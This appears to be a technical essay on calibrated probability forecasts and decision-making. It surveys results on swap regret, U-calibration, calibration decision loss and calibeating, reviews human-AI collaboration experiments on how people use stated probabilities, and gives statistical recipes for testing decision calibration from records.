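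Noarov and colleagues give a method for forecasting case by case so that every user on a list ends up with low swap regret. After T forecasts of a yes-or-no event, each user's swap regret is at most of the order of

L × √(|A| ln(N|A|T) / T)

where N is the number of users on the list. Since N appears only inside a logarithm, adding users costs little accuracy. For users with two actions and 10,000 forecasts, lengthening the list from 10 users to 10,000 raises this expression by about a quarter. The computing time per forecast does rise, but only polynomially.

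The list can cover circumstances as well as payoffs. For example, a clinic could ask for forecasts that are unbiased across the cases where it takes each action, separately for patients above and below 65. It would then know that consistently replacing one action with another in either age group could not have helped much. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) includes a related guarantee that allows an action to be replaced with a rule that uses other information about each case. That guarantee requires the forecasts to meet a further condition tied to those rules.

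However, listing a fine grid of sample payoffs does not protect everybody, even if each real user is close to someone on the list. Roth and Shi constructed their example of the users with thresholds of 49% and 50% to show this. A tiny change in payoffs can move a user's threshold past a forecast that the system often gives, which changes the user's action in a large group of cases.

### Every possible task

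Full calibration protects all users who best respond to the forecasts, whatever their payoffs, because, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1997, they have no swap regret. Foster and Vohra were studying games in which each player forecasts the effects of what the others will do. If all the players best respond to calibrated forecasts, play over many rounds approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no player, knowing only which action it assigns to them, would gain by taking another. Traffic lights are a familiar example, since a driver with a green light does best to go when the cross traffic has a red one.

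A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of play in which no player has any swap regret, so the second result follows from the first. Players can still do badly in a correlated equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual betrayal, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

Like Gopalan and Hu, *Proper Calibeating* also proves the converse, that only calibrated forecasts leave every user with bounded payoffs free of regret. That theorem's regret is stricter than swap regret, because the user can choose a different replacement action for each forecast value, even where several values led to the same action. The neighbour who decoded the forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99% made this kind of change, although the grower had no swap regret.

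### Calibration without knowledge

In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can achieve calibration in the long run on any sequence of events without knowing anything about the subject. This holds even if the sequence comes from an adversary who knows the forecaster's method.

The forecaster has to randomize. Hu and Wu (2024) explain in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* that an adversary can easily defeat a forecaster who does not. The adversary works out the next forecast, prevents the event if the forecast is above 50%, and makes it happen otherwise, so the expected calibration error is at least one half. If the forecaster draws the forecast at random, the adversary may know the probability of each possible forecast but must choose the outcome without knowing which one was drawn.

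To see why this helps, suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 0.1 and tracks how many more or fewer events occur than predicted at each value. So far, 3 more events than predicted have occurred at 0.6, and 3 fewer at 0.7. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between these two values.

- If the event happens, a forecast of 0.6 increases the surplus there by 0.4, while a forecast of 0.7 reduces the deficit there by 0.3. The total error rises by 0.05 on average.
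- If it does not happen, a forecast of 0.6 reduces the surplus by 0.6, while a forecast of 0.7 increases the deficit by 0.7. The total error again rises by 0.05 on average.

The expected error is the same whatever the outcome, so the forecaster does not need to predict the outcome. If the surplus and deficit were unequal, a biased coin would also work. Events cannot happen less often than a forecast of 0 predicts, or more often than a forecast of 1 predicts, so there is always either a value with no error, which the forecaster can use, or a suitable pair of neighbouring values.

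A finer grid reduces the 0.05, but it also spreads the forecasts over more values, each with its own random error. Zhang (2026) describes this tradeoff in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*. With m values and T forecasts, the grid's spacing contributes an error of about T/m, and the random errors contribute about √(mT). The total is smallest when m is about T^(1/3), where it is about T^(2/3).

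A pass is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands the subject. However, the method only works if the forecaster is given each outcome before making later forecasts. A chatbot whose training is fixed and who isn't given the outcomes could not use it, so a pass on new questions would show that the chatbot had learned at least some correct averages, if only the overall rate.

An evaluator can demand more by comparing the system with a reference forecaster, such as a national weather service. The system "calibeats" the reference if its Brier score is at least as good as the reference's would be after replacing each probability the reference stated with how often the event happened when it stated that probability. *Proper Calibeating* shows that a system can calibeat the reference under the Brier score but not under another proper scoring rule, even when both forecasters are perfectly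 calibrated. Since each scoring rule corresponds to a decision task, some users could still do better with the reference. Proper calibeating means calibeating the reference under every bounded proper scoring rule.

A stronger condition, complete calibeating, requires forecasts to be right on average within every combination of the system's forecast and the reference forecast. *Proper Calibeating* proves that this condition holds exactly when every user with bounded payoffs has no regret and would gain nothing by also looking at the reference. A forecaster can meet the condition by reading the reference's forecasts first and adjusting its own, so to learn whether a system has information of its own, the evaluator needs a reference the system has not seen.

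### Protecting everyone with fewer forecasts

Protecting every user through full calibration can take a very long time. At the T^(2/3) rate for total error, the expected calibration error, which is an average, shrinks like T^(−1/3), so dividing it by ten takes 1,000 times as many forecasts. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) was the first paper to improve on this rate. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the best explicit rate so far, a total error of about T^0.663. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes about 930 times as many forecasts. Zhang's method also improves on T^(2/3), by an unspecified amount, and runs in polynomial time. An adversary can force a total error of order T^0.544, so even the best possible method would need about 156 times as many forecasts for a tenfold improvement.

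*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives each user a weaker guarantee so that all users can be protected sooner. U-calibration error is the most that any user with bounded payoffs could have gained by following one fixed forecast throughout. The best fixed forecast is the overall event rate. This gain is called external regret, and it is low for every user exactly when the U-calibration error is small. Minimizing the Brier score alone does not ensure this, but the paper gives a method whose average error shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. Reducing the average error tenfold therefore takes only 100 times as many forecasts.

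For users with two actions, low external regret is almost as good as low swap regret. Such a user can replace the first action with the second, the second with the first, or both. Making only one of these replacements means taking the same action every time, so it gains at most the external regret. Making both gains at most twice that, which bounds the swap regret.

With three actions, a user can have high swap regret and no external regret. Suppose frost damage to bare trees costs a grower 1 per night. The grower can leave the trees bare, use a fleece that costs 0.1 and halves the damage, or use full covers that cost 0.35 and prevent it. On 100 nights the forecast is 0 and frost never comes. On another 100 the forecast is 0.4, which makes the fleece look best, but frost comes on 80 of them. The grower loses 50 in total. No fixed action would have done better, since over all 200 nights the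 fleece would have lost 60, full covers 70 and bare trees 80. In fact, the U-calibration error of these forecasts is zero. Yet using full covers instead of the fleece whenever the forecast was 0.4 would have saved 15.

Roth and Shi showed that a forecaster can protect everyone against swap regret without first achieving a small expected calibration error. They use the fact that the forecasts leading a user to a given action form an unbroken range. If an action is best at 30% and at 50%, it is also best at 40%. A forecaster who gives only whole percentages therefore has 5,151 ranges to consider, whatever the users' payoffs are. Noarov and colleagues' method can use these ranges as its list.

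This differs from full calibration even though some of the ranges contain only one percentage. Expected calibration error adds the errors at every percentage, while a user with three actions is affected only by the errors in three ranges. Roth and Shi obtain swap regret of at most about L|A|√(ln T / T) for every user. Their guarantees are weaker when forecasts consist of several numbers. With two numbers, regret shrinks roughly like T^(−3/8). With more, it shrinks like T^(−1/3), and only if the forecaster knows the maximum number of actions and users change their behaviour gradually as the forecast changes.

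Even for yes-or-no events, Roth and Shi's bound grows with the number of actions. Hu and Wu remove this dependence. They measure forecasts by calibration decision loss, which they define as the largest gain that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 would get from correcting each forecast value to its observed event rate. This equals the largest swap regret that any such user suffers by best responding to the forecasts. The two are equal because tasks can have any number of actions, so in some tasks every forecast value leads to a different action.

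Hu and Wu give a method whose calibration decision loss shrinks at a rate of log T / √T, where T is the number of forecasts. No method can do much better, since even forecasting a series of fair coin tosses leads to a loss of order 1/√T.

Calibration decision loss can shrink faster than expected calibration error because many errors hardly affect decisions. Suppose forecasts of frost are spread evenly over the scale and are all too low by 0.05, so the expected calibration error is 0.05. A grower choosing whether to cover the trees is misled only if the forecast is less than 0.05 below the threshold, which happens on about 5% of nights. The average loss on those nights is 0.025, so the average over all nights is little more than 0.001. Hu and Wu prove that calibration decision loss lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error.

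The table compares the guarantees for yes-or-no events, leaving out constant factors. Each rate holds even if the forecaster knows nothing about the subject.

| Standard | Users covered | What the user could not have gained much by | Error after T forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased forecasts for N listed users with a fixed number of actions | Those on the list | Swapping actions | √(ln(NT) / T) |
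| Low U-calibration error | Everyone | Taking one fixed action | 1 / √T |
| Unbiased forecasts within every range | Everyone | Swapping actions | Number of actions × √(ln T / T) |
| Low calibration decision loss | Everyone | Choosing a new action for each forecast value | log T / √T |
| Low expected calibration error | Everyone | Choosing a new action for each forecast value | T^(−0.337) |

### A chatbot with unknown users

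Nobody can list the payoffs of everyone who asks a chatbot for a probability. For yes-or-no questions, calibration decision loss is the most suitable standard, because it covers all of these people and measures how much they could lose. If this loss is 0.04, someone whose payoffs vary by at most £500 loses no more than £20 per decision on average by taking the forecasts at face value. U-calibration would be enough if people chose only between acting and not acting, but many have more options. A system could fail a standard based on expected calibration error even if its faults would cause nobody a large loss.

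Hu and Wu also relate calibration decision loss to the reliability term of the Brier score, which many evaluators already calculate. The loss is at least as large as the reliability term and at most twice its square root, so if the reliability term is 0.0004, the loss is at most 0.04. However, both figures are difficult to estimate from a limited record.

The worst-off user in this calculation may have a threshold that no real decision has. Also, even a small loss on the 0-to-1 scale could be serious for someone deciding whether to go to hospital. It makes sense to add a short list of high-stakes decisions that people are known to bring to the chatbot, and to check the bias within each action separately for those decisions.

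Users also differ in the questions they ask. Suppose a chatbot often gives a 70% chance of on-time arrival, half the time for visas and half for parcels. The visas arrive on time in 60% of cases and the parcels in 80%. Together, these forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration decision loss is zero. But a traveller who asks only about visas, and who should postpone the trip if the chance is below 65%, will go ahead when they should wait. An evaluator should therefore calculate the loss for each common kind of question as well as for the whole record.

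Questions with many possible answers are harder. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (Luo and Senapati, 2024) shows that with K possible outcomes, the best achievable total U-calibration error over T forecasts grows like √(KT), a manageable rate. But low U-calibration error guarantees only low external regret. Full calibration is far more demanding. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves that with many outcomes, the number of forecasts needed can grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For such questions, the evaluator has to go back to a list of decisions, and should publish it so that people can see whether theirs is included.

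## Choosing the action to condition on: the computed best response or what people do

The guarantees described so far are for a user who takes forecasts at face value, so they group cases by the action that such a user would take. An evaluator can compute this action from the forecast and the user's payoffs. A hospital's log instead records the action a doctor took after reading the forecast and examining the patient. Grouping cases by the recorded action doesn't require the evaluator to know anyone's payoffs, but it is a different test, and the same forecasts can pass one test and fail the other.

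### Two hundred patients with the same forecast

Suppose a system gives each of 200 patients a 0.3 probability of having a disease, and a doctor decides whom to send for a scan. The loss is 0.2 for a scan and 1 for a missed case, so the threshold for scanning is a probability of 0.2. Assume scanning doesn't change who has the disease and everyone's condition eventually becomes known, although both assumptions often fail in medicine.

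While examining the patients, the doctor notices a sign that the system has no record of. Half of the patients have it. The disease rate is 0.5 among those with the sign and 0.1 among those without. The doctor scans only the patients with the sign.

| Grouping | Patients | Average forecast | Disease rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed best response: scan | 200 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Action taken: scan | 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
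| Action taken: no scan | 100 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 200 patients had the disease, as predicted, yet they are biased by 0.2 within each action the doctor took. This bias shows that the doctor's choices carry information about the disease that the forecasts lack, not that the forecasts were faulty. No correction to the number 0.3 could close both gaps, because the system gives both groups the same number. Raising it to 0.5 would make it right for the scanned patients but even more wrong for the others. The only way to close both gaps is to give the system the sign as an input.

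An evaluator with enough cases at each forecast value can separate the two explanations. Let r(p) be the event rate among all cases with forecast p, whatever action the user took. Then, within the cases where the user took a given action,

event rate − average forecast = average of [r(p) − p] + average of [y − r(p)]

The first average on the right is the error in the forecasts. The second is the amount by which outcomes in this group differ from those of other cases with the same forecasts, and it can come only from chance or from information in the user's choice. For the doctor's scanned patients, the two averages are 0 and 0.2. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 0.2, because if the doctor had picked 100 of the 200 patients at random, about 30 of them would have had the disease, give or take 3, and 50 did.

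The bias can be the same size whether the user uses the information well or badly. A doctor who scans only patients with the sign loses 20 on scans and 10 on missed cases, which is 10 less than the loss from scanning everyone. A doctor who misunderstood the sign and scanned the other 100 patients would produce gaps of the same size in the opposite directions, and would lose 70.

Faulty forecasts can also pass when the evaluator groups cases by the action taken, because the test checks little more than the overall average if the actions are unrelated to the forecasts. The earlier frost record contains 310 predicted frosts and 310 observed ones, though the forecasts of 0.3 and 0.6 are both wrong. If a grower tosses a coin each night to decide whether to cover the trees, the average forecast and the frost rate will both be close to 0.31 on covered and uncovered nights alike. The forecasts would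 pass, even though a grower with a threshold of 0.55 would lose money by trusting them.

Passing the test with recorded actions also does not limit the user's swap regret. The earlier proof required the chosen action to look at least as good as any other at every forecast in its group. Computed best responses meet this condition by definition, but recorded actions may not. For example, a doctor who scanned a random half of the 200 patients would have unbiased groups, on average, but could have saved 10 by scanning the other half too. The doctor who uses the sign correctly has no swap regret, even though the groups are biased.

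Real doctors do seem to have information of this kind. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) uses a hypothesis test to check whether emergency physicians treating acute gastrointestinal bleeding use valuable information that the standard risk score does not have. The results favour having experts work with an algorithm even where the algorithm is much more accurate than they are. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, build on this idea by looking for groups of cases that "look the same" to an algorithm but that experts can tell apart. They find that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgment still improves the predictions for some cases that can be identified in advance.

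### Users who know something else

In a 2024 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman objected to the claim that calibration is all a forecaster needs for good decisions. The claim is true, and in Hullman's view nearly a tautology, for a user who knows only the forecast. But organizations usually keep a human expert involved because they expect the expert to know more. A doctor can ask the patient further questions, or notice a mood that no database records. If the doctor only did what the forecast implied, the hospital could automate the decision.

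The objection applies to decision calibration too. Kiyani and colleagues show that best responding is the safest policy, but only compared with other rules based on the forecast. The doctor who uses the sign to decide whether to scan is following a rule outside that comparison, and does better.

Research on AI-assisted decisions commonly measures how often the user turned out to be right. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons against using this measure to settle such cases. A reasonable decision can turn out badly by chance, and a count of correct decisions ignores the different costs of different errors. The second problem is severe in the example of the 200 patients. The doctor is right about 140 of them, 50 with the disease and 90 without. A doctor who never scanned anyone would also be right about 140, but would have a loss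 of 60 instead of 30.

### Calibrated forecasts that mislead an informed user

So far the doctor's extra knowledge has done no harm, since the doctor could simply follow the sign. The decision gets harder when the forecasts vary as well and the doctor has to combine them with the sign. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested a theorem they had proved two years earlier. They had shown that calibrated forecasts can make it impossible for an informed user to reach the best decisions if the user is "sensible", meaning never less inclined to act when the forecast is higher.

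Adding another 200 patients with a forecast of 0.25 shows how this can happen. The system gives the higher forecast of 0.3 to patients with a raised blood marker. Either the disease or a harmless infection can raise the marker, and the doctor's sign helps tell which. In patients without a raised marker, the sign gives no information about the disease. The disease rates are as follows, with 100 patients in each cell.

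| | Forecast 0.25 | Forecast 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sign absent | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The forecasts are still calibrated. But among the 200 patients without the sign, the doctor should scan those with a forecast of 0.25 and not those with a forecast of 0.3, which hardly anyone would think of doing. That policy has a total loss of 30, while the best sensible policy, scanning none of them, has a total loss of 35.

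Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure the problem by the maximum alignment error, the largest drop in the event rate from one group of cases to another in which neither the AI's confidence nor the user's own is lower. In the example it is 0.15, the drop from 0.25 to 0.1 among patients without the sign. They show that a sensible user's shortfall from the best decisions is proportional to this error. If the error is zero, the AI's confidence and the user's are perfectly aligned, and some sensible policy is optimal.

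Their remedy is to calibrate the forecasts separately at each level of the user's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. The system asks the doctor for an initial opinion, then looks up past cases with a similar opinion and forecast and reports how often the disease occurred in them. A forecast of 0.3 would become 0.5 if the doctor had seen the sign and 0.1 otherwise. The doctor could use these numbers without adjusting them.

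To test this on people, they recruited 703 participants for an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black, and stated a confidence. The participant then saw the AI's probability of red and could change the guess. Each point won earned £0.12. The AI gave each probability for two piles, one with a larger share of red cards than stated and one with a correspondingly smaller share, so it was perfectly calibrated by design.

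Three groups of about 100 people played with this same AI, but the game chose the 21 visible cards differently for each group. One group saw a fair sample. Another saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's number. The third saw a sample that hid the difference, with too many black cards when the pile was redder than the AI's number implied and too many red cards when it was blacker. This made the third group's own confidence a poor complement to the AI's, with a maximum alignment error of 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the fair sample and 0.10 for the exaggerated one.

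Participants with the poorly aligned AI gained least from it. In rounds where a participant's first guess was not the better colour, the share who ended up with the better colour was at least 0.15 higher in each of the other two groups. The AI's measured calibration error was lowest in the poorly aligned group, at 0.036 compared with 0.055 and 0.090 in the others, so calibration did not predict how much the AI helped.

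However, these groups differed in the evidence they saw as well as in alignment. The theorem also explains little of the gap, since the best sensible policy would have scored almost equally well in all three. A fourth group, which gives a cleaner comparison, saw cards chosen in the same misleading way, but the AI's numbers had been adjusted with the proposed correction, which Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez fitted on the play of 302 other participants. The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but the share of final guesses that picked the better colour rose by only 0.02. The evidence for this gain was strong in rounds where the first guess was already right and weak in rounds where it was wrong.

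Alignment may matter more for how quickly people learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, consider a user who has to learn from experience when to rely on the AI. With four levels of personal confidence and 13 possible AI probabilities, there are 52 combinations, and in general the user has to learn the right action for each. Under perfect alignment, the user only has to learn four thresholds, one for each level of personal confidence. With H levels of personal confidence and B levels of AI confidence, a learner's total regret over T decisions can reach the order of √(HBT) in general, but under perfect alignment an algorithm can keep it to the order of √(HT log T).

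They replayed the card game and an older dataset, in which 471 people made 15,063 predictions about paintings, sarcasm, US cities and incomes. Although the alignment was never perfect, an algorithm that assumed it learned faster than one that treated each combination separately, except on the income task, where the event rate did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. The algorithms learned from people's recorded confidence, so the results show how hard the learning problem is, not how fast people would solve it. The results also depend on the user finding out what happened, whichever decision they make.

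### How people respond to stated probabilities

People depart from the computed best response partly because they have private information and partly because they misuse the forecast. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied such misuse among professional radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. In the part of the data that *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) analyses, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

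The AI did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists knew that its scores were well calibrated, but according to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), many still overrode its confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. The original explanation, as summarized in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), is that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and neglected the overlap between its information and theirs.

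Neglecting the overlap can cause large errors. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 30%. The AI sees the shadow and forecasts 30%. A radiologist who treats the same shadow as new evidence will adjust for it again and arrive at 62%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that extra information never hurts a perfectly rational decision-maker, but can worsen the decisions of someone who makes this error.

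*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better calibrated forecasts change what people do, using two neural networks, one forecasting rain in Australia and the other loan repayment. Recalibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. In the rain experiment, 150 online workers each saw 20 forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan experiment, 175 workers played loan officers, rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans before and after seeing the forecast, and received small bonuses for good decisions. Each worker saw only one version of the forecasts.

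Recalibration alone barely changed how much people said they trusted the system or how closely their actions followed the forecasts. This is not very surprising. Chance can shift an observed frequency by about 0.1 over 20 forecasts, so nobody could have noticed errors of this size from experience.

Adjusting the forecasts for how people weigh probabilities did have an effect. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. With the parameter that Nizri and colleagues took from an earlier survey, a stated 90% influences people about as much as 79% should, and a stated 10% as much as 17% should. To compensate, they made the calibrated forecasts more extreme. In both experiments, people's actions then correlated more strongly with the forecasts than under plain calibration.

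A stronger correlation does not prove better decisions, and the rain experiment attached no payoff to people's decisions. But the result shows that the two tests can conflict. A system that shows 90% when the true rate is 80% may bring people's actions closer to the best response to 80%, but it will mislead anyone who takes the 90% at face value and whose threshold for acting lies between 80% and 90%. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) had already found that presenting a calibrated AI as more confident than it was could improve the accuracy of people's final decisions.

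People can also learn to correct an AI's numbers themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants complete 50 rounds in which an AI said which colour of moving dots was more numerous and they judged whether it was right. After each round, participants learned whether their judgment was correct. The numbers of dots were equal, so the only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence. The AI was right half the time in every condition.

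| AI's confidence | Accuracy in first 10 rounds | Accuracy in last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants coped well with confidence that was uniformly too high or too low. Reversed confidence was much harder. In that condition, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, meaning their accuracy did not exceed 60% in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Even the "standard" AI was not calibrated. Li and Steyvers's distributions imply that it was right about 96% of the time when it stated 60% confidence, and participants learned that too.

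These results suggest that someone who uses a system daily and sees the outcomes quickly may lose little from a consistent bias, because they can learn to correct for it. A person who asks a chatbot one question about a visa doesn't have that chance. The experiment also made learning unusually easy, with instant feedback and no other information to weigh. Because users can learn, the behaviour an evaluator sees in a log can differ between the first month and the sixth even if the forecasts have not changed.

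A November 2026 experiment, *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, tested what people retain after the AI is removed. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the true answer each time, then judged 100 more and saw an AI's prediction instead, and finally judged 180 without help. The AI classified about 94% of cells correctly. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 1, and a third saw only the AI's classification.

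Only the group with the original, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. The reliability term of their Brier scores fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while it barely changed in the other two groups. At the start, almost half of the novices' answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, although they classified only about 70% of cells correctly. Seeing cautious AI probabilities improved their calibration more than seeing confident ones, even though the AI's accuracy justified the confidence.

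They learned a general level of caution but not which cells were difficult, and their accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did. The experiment also measured unaided judgment, so it does not show that a miscalibrated display helps people who still have the AI in front of them. In that situation, Vodrahalli and colleagues' results point the other way, since more confidence helped. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* itself recommends keeping the model's calibrated probability available and openly labelling any number altered for teaching.

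### Modelling imprecise users

Between a perfect user and a log of real behaviour there is a middle course, which is to model the user's mistakes. The usual model is quantal response, which economists have used since the 1970s. A quantal-response user is more likely to choose an action the better it looks, but does not always choose the best one. If v(a, p) is the expected payoff of action a at forecast p, the probability of choosing a is proportional to

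exp(η · v(a, p))

where η measures how precise the user is. At η = 0 the user chooses at random, and as η grows the choices approach exact best responses. With η = 10 and a threshold of 0.2, a user covers the trees on 27% of nights with a forecast of 0.1, 73% of nights with a forecast of 0.3 and 98% of nights with a forecast of 0.6.

An evaluator can then apply decision calibration almost as before, but counts each case towards every action in proportion to the probability that the modelled user takes it. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* defines the standard this way to suit what it calls naive decision makers. In the frost record, the errors at 0.3 and 0.6 cancelled for the grower with a threshold of 0.2, but they do not quite cancel for an imprecise version of this grower. Frosts are 0.012 less frequent than forecast on covered nights and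 0.020 more frequent on uncovered ones.

The model also removes some of the sudden jumps in the sharp version of the standard. If the two users in Roth and Shi's example, with thresholds of 49% and 50%, both have η = 10, each acts about half the time at either forecast, so they get nearly the same results. Tang and colleagues prove that forecasts meeting the smoothed standard leave quantal-response users with little swap regret. Part of the argument is that these users earn almost as much as exact best responders, because they seldom choose an action that looks much worse than the best one.

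But quantal response models a user's errors, not any knowledge the user has beyond the forecast. The modelled user's choices depend only on the forecast and on noise unrelated to the outcome, so calibrated forecasts remain unbiased within every action. The model therefore cannot reproduce the gaps of 0.2 among the 200 patients. Fitting it to the log would also be misleading. The doctor scanned exactly half of the patients with a forecast of 0.3, and only η = 0 gives this result. That value would mean the doctor was choosing at random, but the doctor did better than anyone could by following the forecasts.

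### Matching the test to the purpose

| What the evaluator wants to know | How to group the cases |
|---|---|
| Whether users can take the forecasts at face value | By computed best response |
| Whether this still holds if users make small errors | By modelled noisy response |
| Whether users know something the system does not | By action taken, among cases with the same forecast |
| Whether the forecasts suit an expert who already has an opinion | By the expert's initial opinion, and then by computed best response |

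The computed best response is the right choice for judging a forecaster. It holds the system responsible only for its forecasts, so a system does not fail because its users are skilled or pass because they ignore it. It also lets an evaluator compare systems before anyone has used them. However, the evaluator must know the payoffs or test a range of plausible thresholds. Quantal response is a useful check when a small change in the threshold would alter the result, but the evaluator should choose η from evidence about how consistently people act on forecasts when they have no other information.

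An evaluator who groups cases by the action taken should treat a gap as a reason to investigate. If the gap remains even though the forecasts are accurate at each value, the evaluator should ask the users what they noticed and check whether the system could use it as an input. None of these groupings shows whether the forecasts improve decisions, which requires comparing decisions made with and without the forecasts, as in the radiology experiment.

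The test in the last row of the table requires the doctor's opinion from before the forecast appeared, which most logs do not contain. If the system shows its forecast first, the doctor's later opinion already includes it, and nobody can recover the original from the log. The 200 forecasts would fail this test by 0.2 both with and without the sign, and here the failure matters in practice because the doctor should not take 0.3 at face value after seeing the sign.

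## Testing the standard from records

If an evaluator knows the user's payoffs, testing decision calibration takes little more than a spreadsheet.

1. Log each forecast when the system gives it, with the exact event, its deadline and the version of the system. Add the outcome once it is known.
2. Compute the best response to each forecast from the user's payoffs, whatever the user actually did.
3. For each action, average the outcome minus the forecast over all cases with that best response.
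4. Attach an interval to each average. For n independent cases whose differences have standard deviation s, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96s/√n.

The frost record gives these results for the two growers, whose thresholds are 0.2 and 0.55.

| Threshold and action | Nights | Average gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, cover | 600 | 0 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| 0.2, leave uncovered | 400 | 0 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
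| 0.55, cover | 300 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| 0.55, leave uncovered | 700 | +0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 |

The forecasts fail for the second grower because both intervals exclude zero. It is less clear whether they pass for the first. The gaps are zero, but the interval for covered nights still allows a bias of 0.04 in either direction. The evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand how much bias is acceptable, and pass the forecasts only if the whole interval lies within that tolerance. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) treats the choices of tolerance, error measure and statistical test as separate design decisions.

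### How many cases the test needs

The number of cases needed to find a bias b within one action is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × r(1 − r) / b²

where r is the event rate. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a bias that is really there. Near an event rate of 0.45, finding a bias of 0.05 takes about 780 independent resolved cases per action, and finding a bias of 0.02 takes about 4,850. Showing that forecasts are good takes longer than catching bad ones. Even if the forecasts are unbiased, the evaluator needs about 1,040 cases per action for an 80% chance that the whole interval lies within 0.05 of zero.

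The test needs many more forecasts when an action is rare. If the best response is to act in only 2% of cases, collecting 780 of those cases takes 39,000 forecasts. When finding out what happened is expensive, the evaluator can follow up every case of the rare action and a random sample of the others. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which uses a model to extract data from police reports of crashes, similarly uses the model's own probabilities to choose which cases to check, so that the sample includes enough from the middle of the range, where cases are scarce. A bias of 0.05 in 2% of cases lowers the average payoff only slightly, by at most 0.002 per decision for payoffs between 0 and 1, but the harm in an individual case can still be serious if the rare action is emergency surgery.

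Related cases carry less information than independent ones. Suppose the system forecasts frost for 20 orchards in the same valley, and the forecast errors of any two orchards on the same night have a correlation of 0.1. The required number of cases then rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 2,260. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to about 8,200. The same problem occurs with 20 questions to a chatbot about the same election. Treating each night or each election as one unit when calculating the interval corrects for this.

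Adding users raises the number of cases needed by much less, because the same forecasts serve all of them. With 20 users and three actions each, there are 60 averages to test, and about three would fail by chance at the 95% level even if all were unbiased. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% false-alarm rate by 60, which raises the requirement from 780 to about 1,730 cases per action. For 1,000 users with two actions each, the requirement is about 2,530.

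An evaluator who checks again every week will eventually raise a false alarm. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* offers e-values for this situation. An e-value is like the money held by someone who starts with 1 and bets against the forecasts at the odds they imply. If cases are independent and the forecasts are unbiased for an action, the chance that this money ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks.

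### Why a record cannot reveal the worst-case loss

When the users are unknown, an evaluator would like to estimate calibration decision loss, the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose through miscalibration. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) ask that such a measure be both. Calibration decision loss is actionable, because a small value limits what users can lose, but it is not testable, because a finite record is not enough to estimate it.

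A short proof in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each event happens with exactly the stated probability, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and no user has any true swap regret. One user names a number a between 0 and 1 and receives 1 − (a − y)², where y is the outcome.

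1. The best response to a forecast p is to name p.
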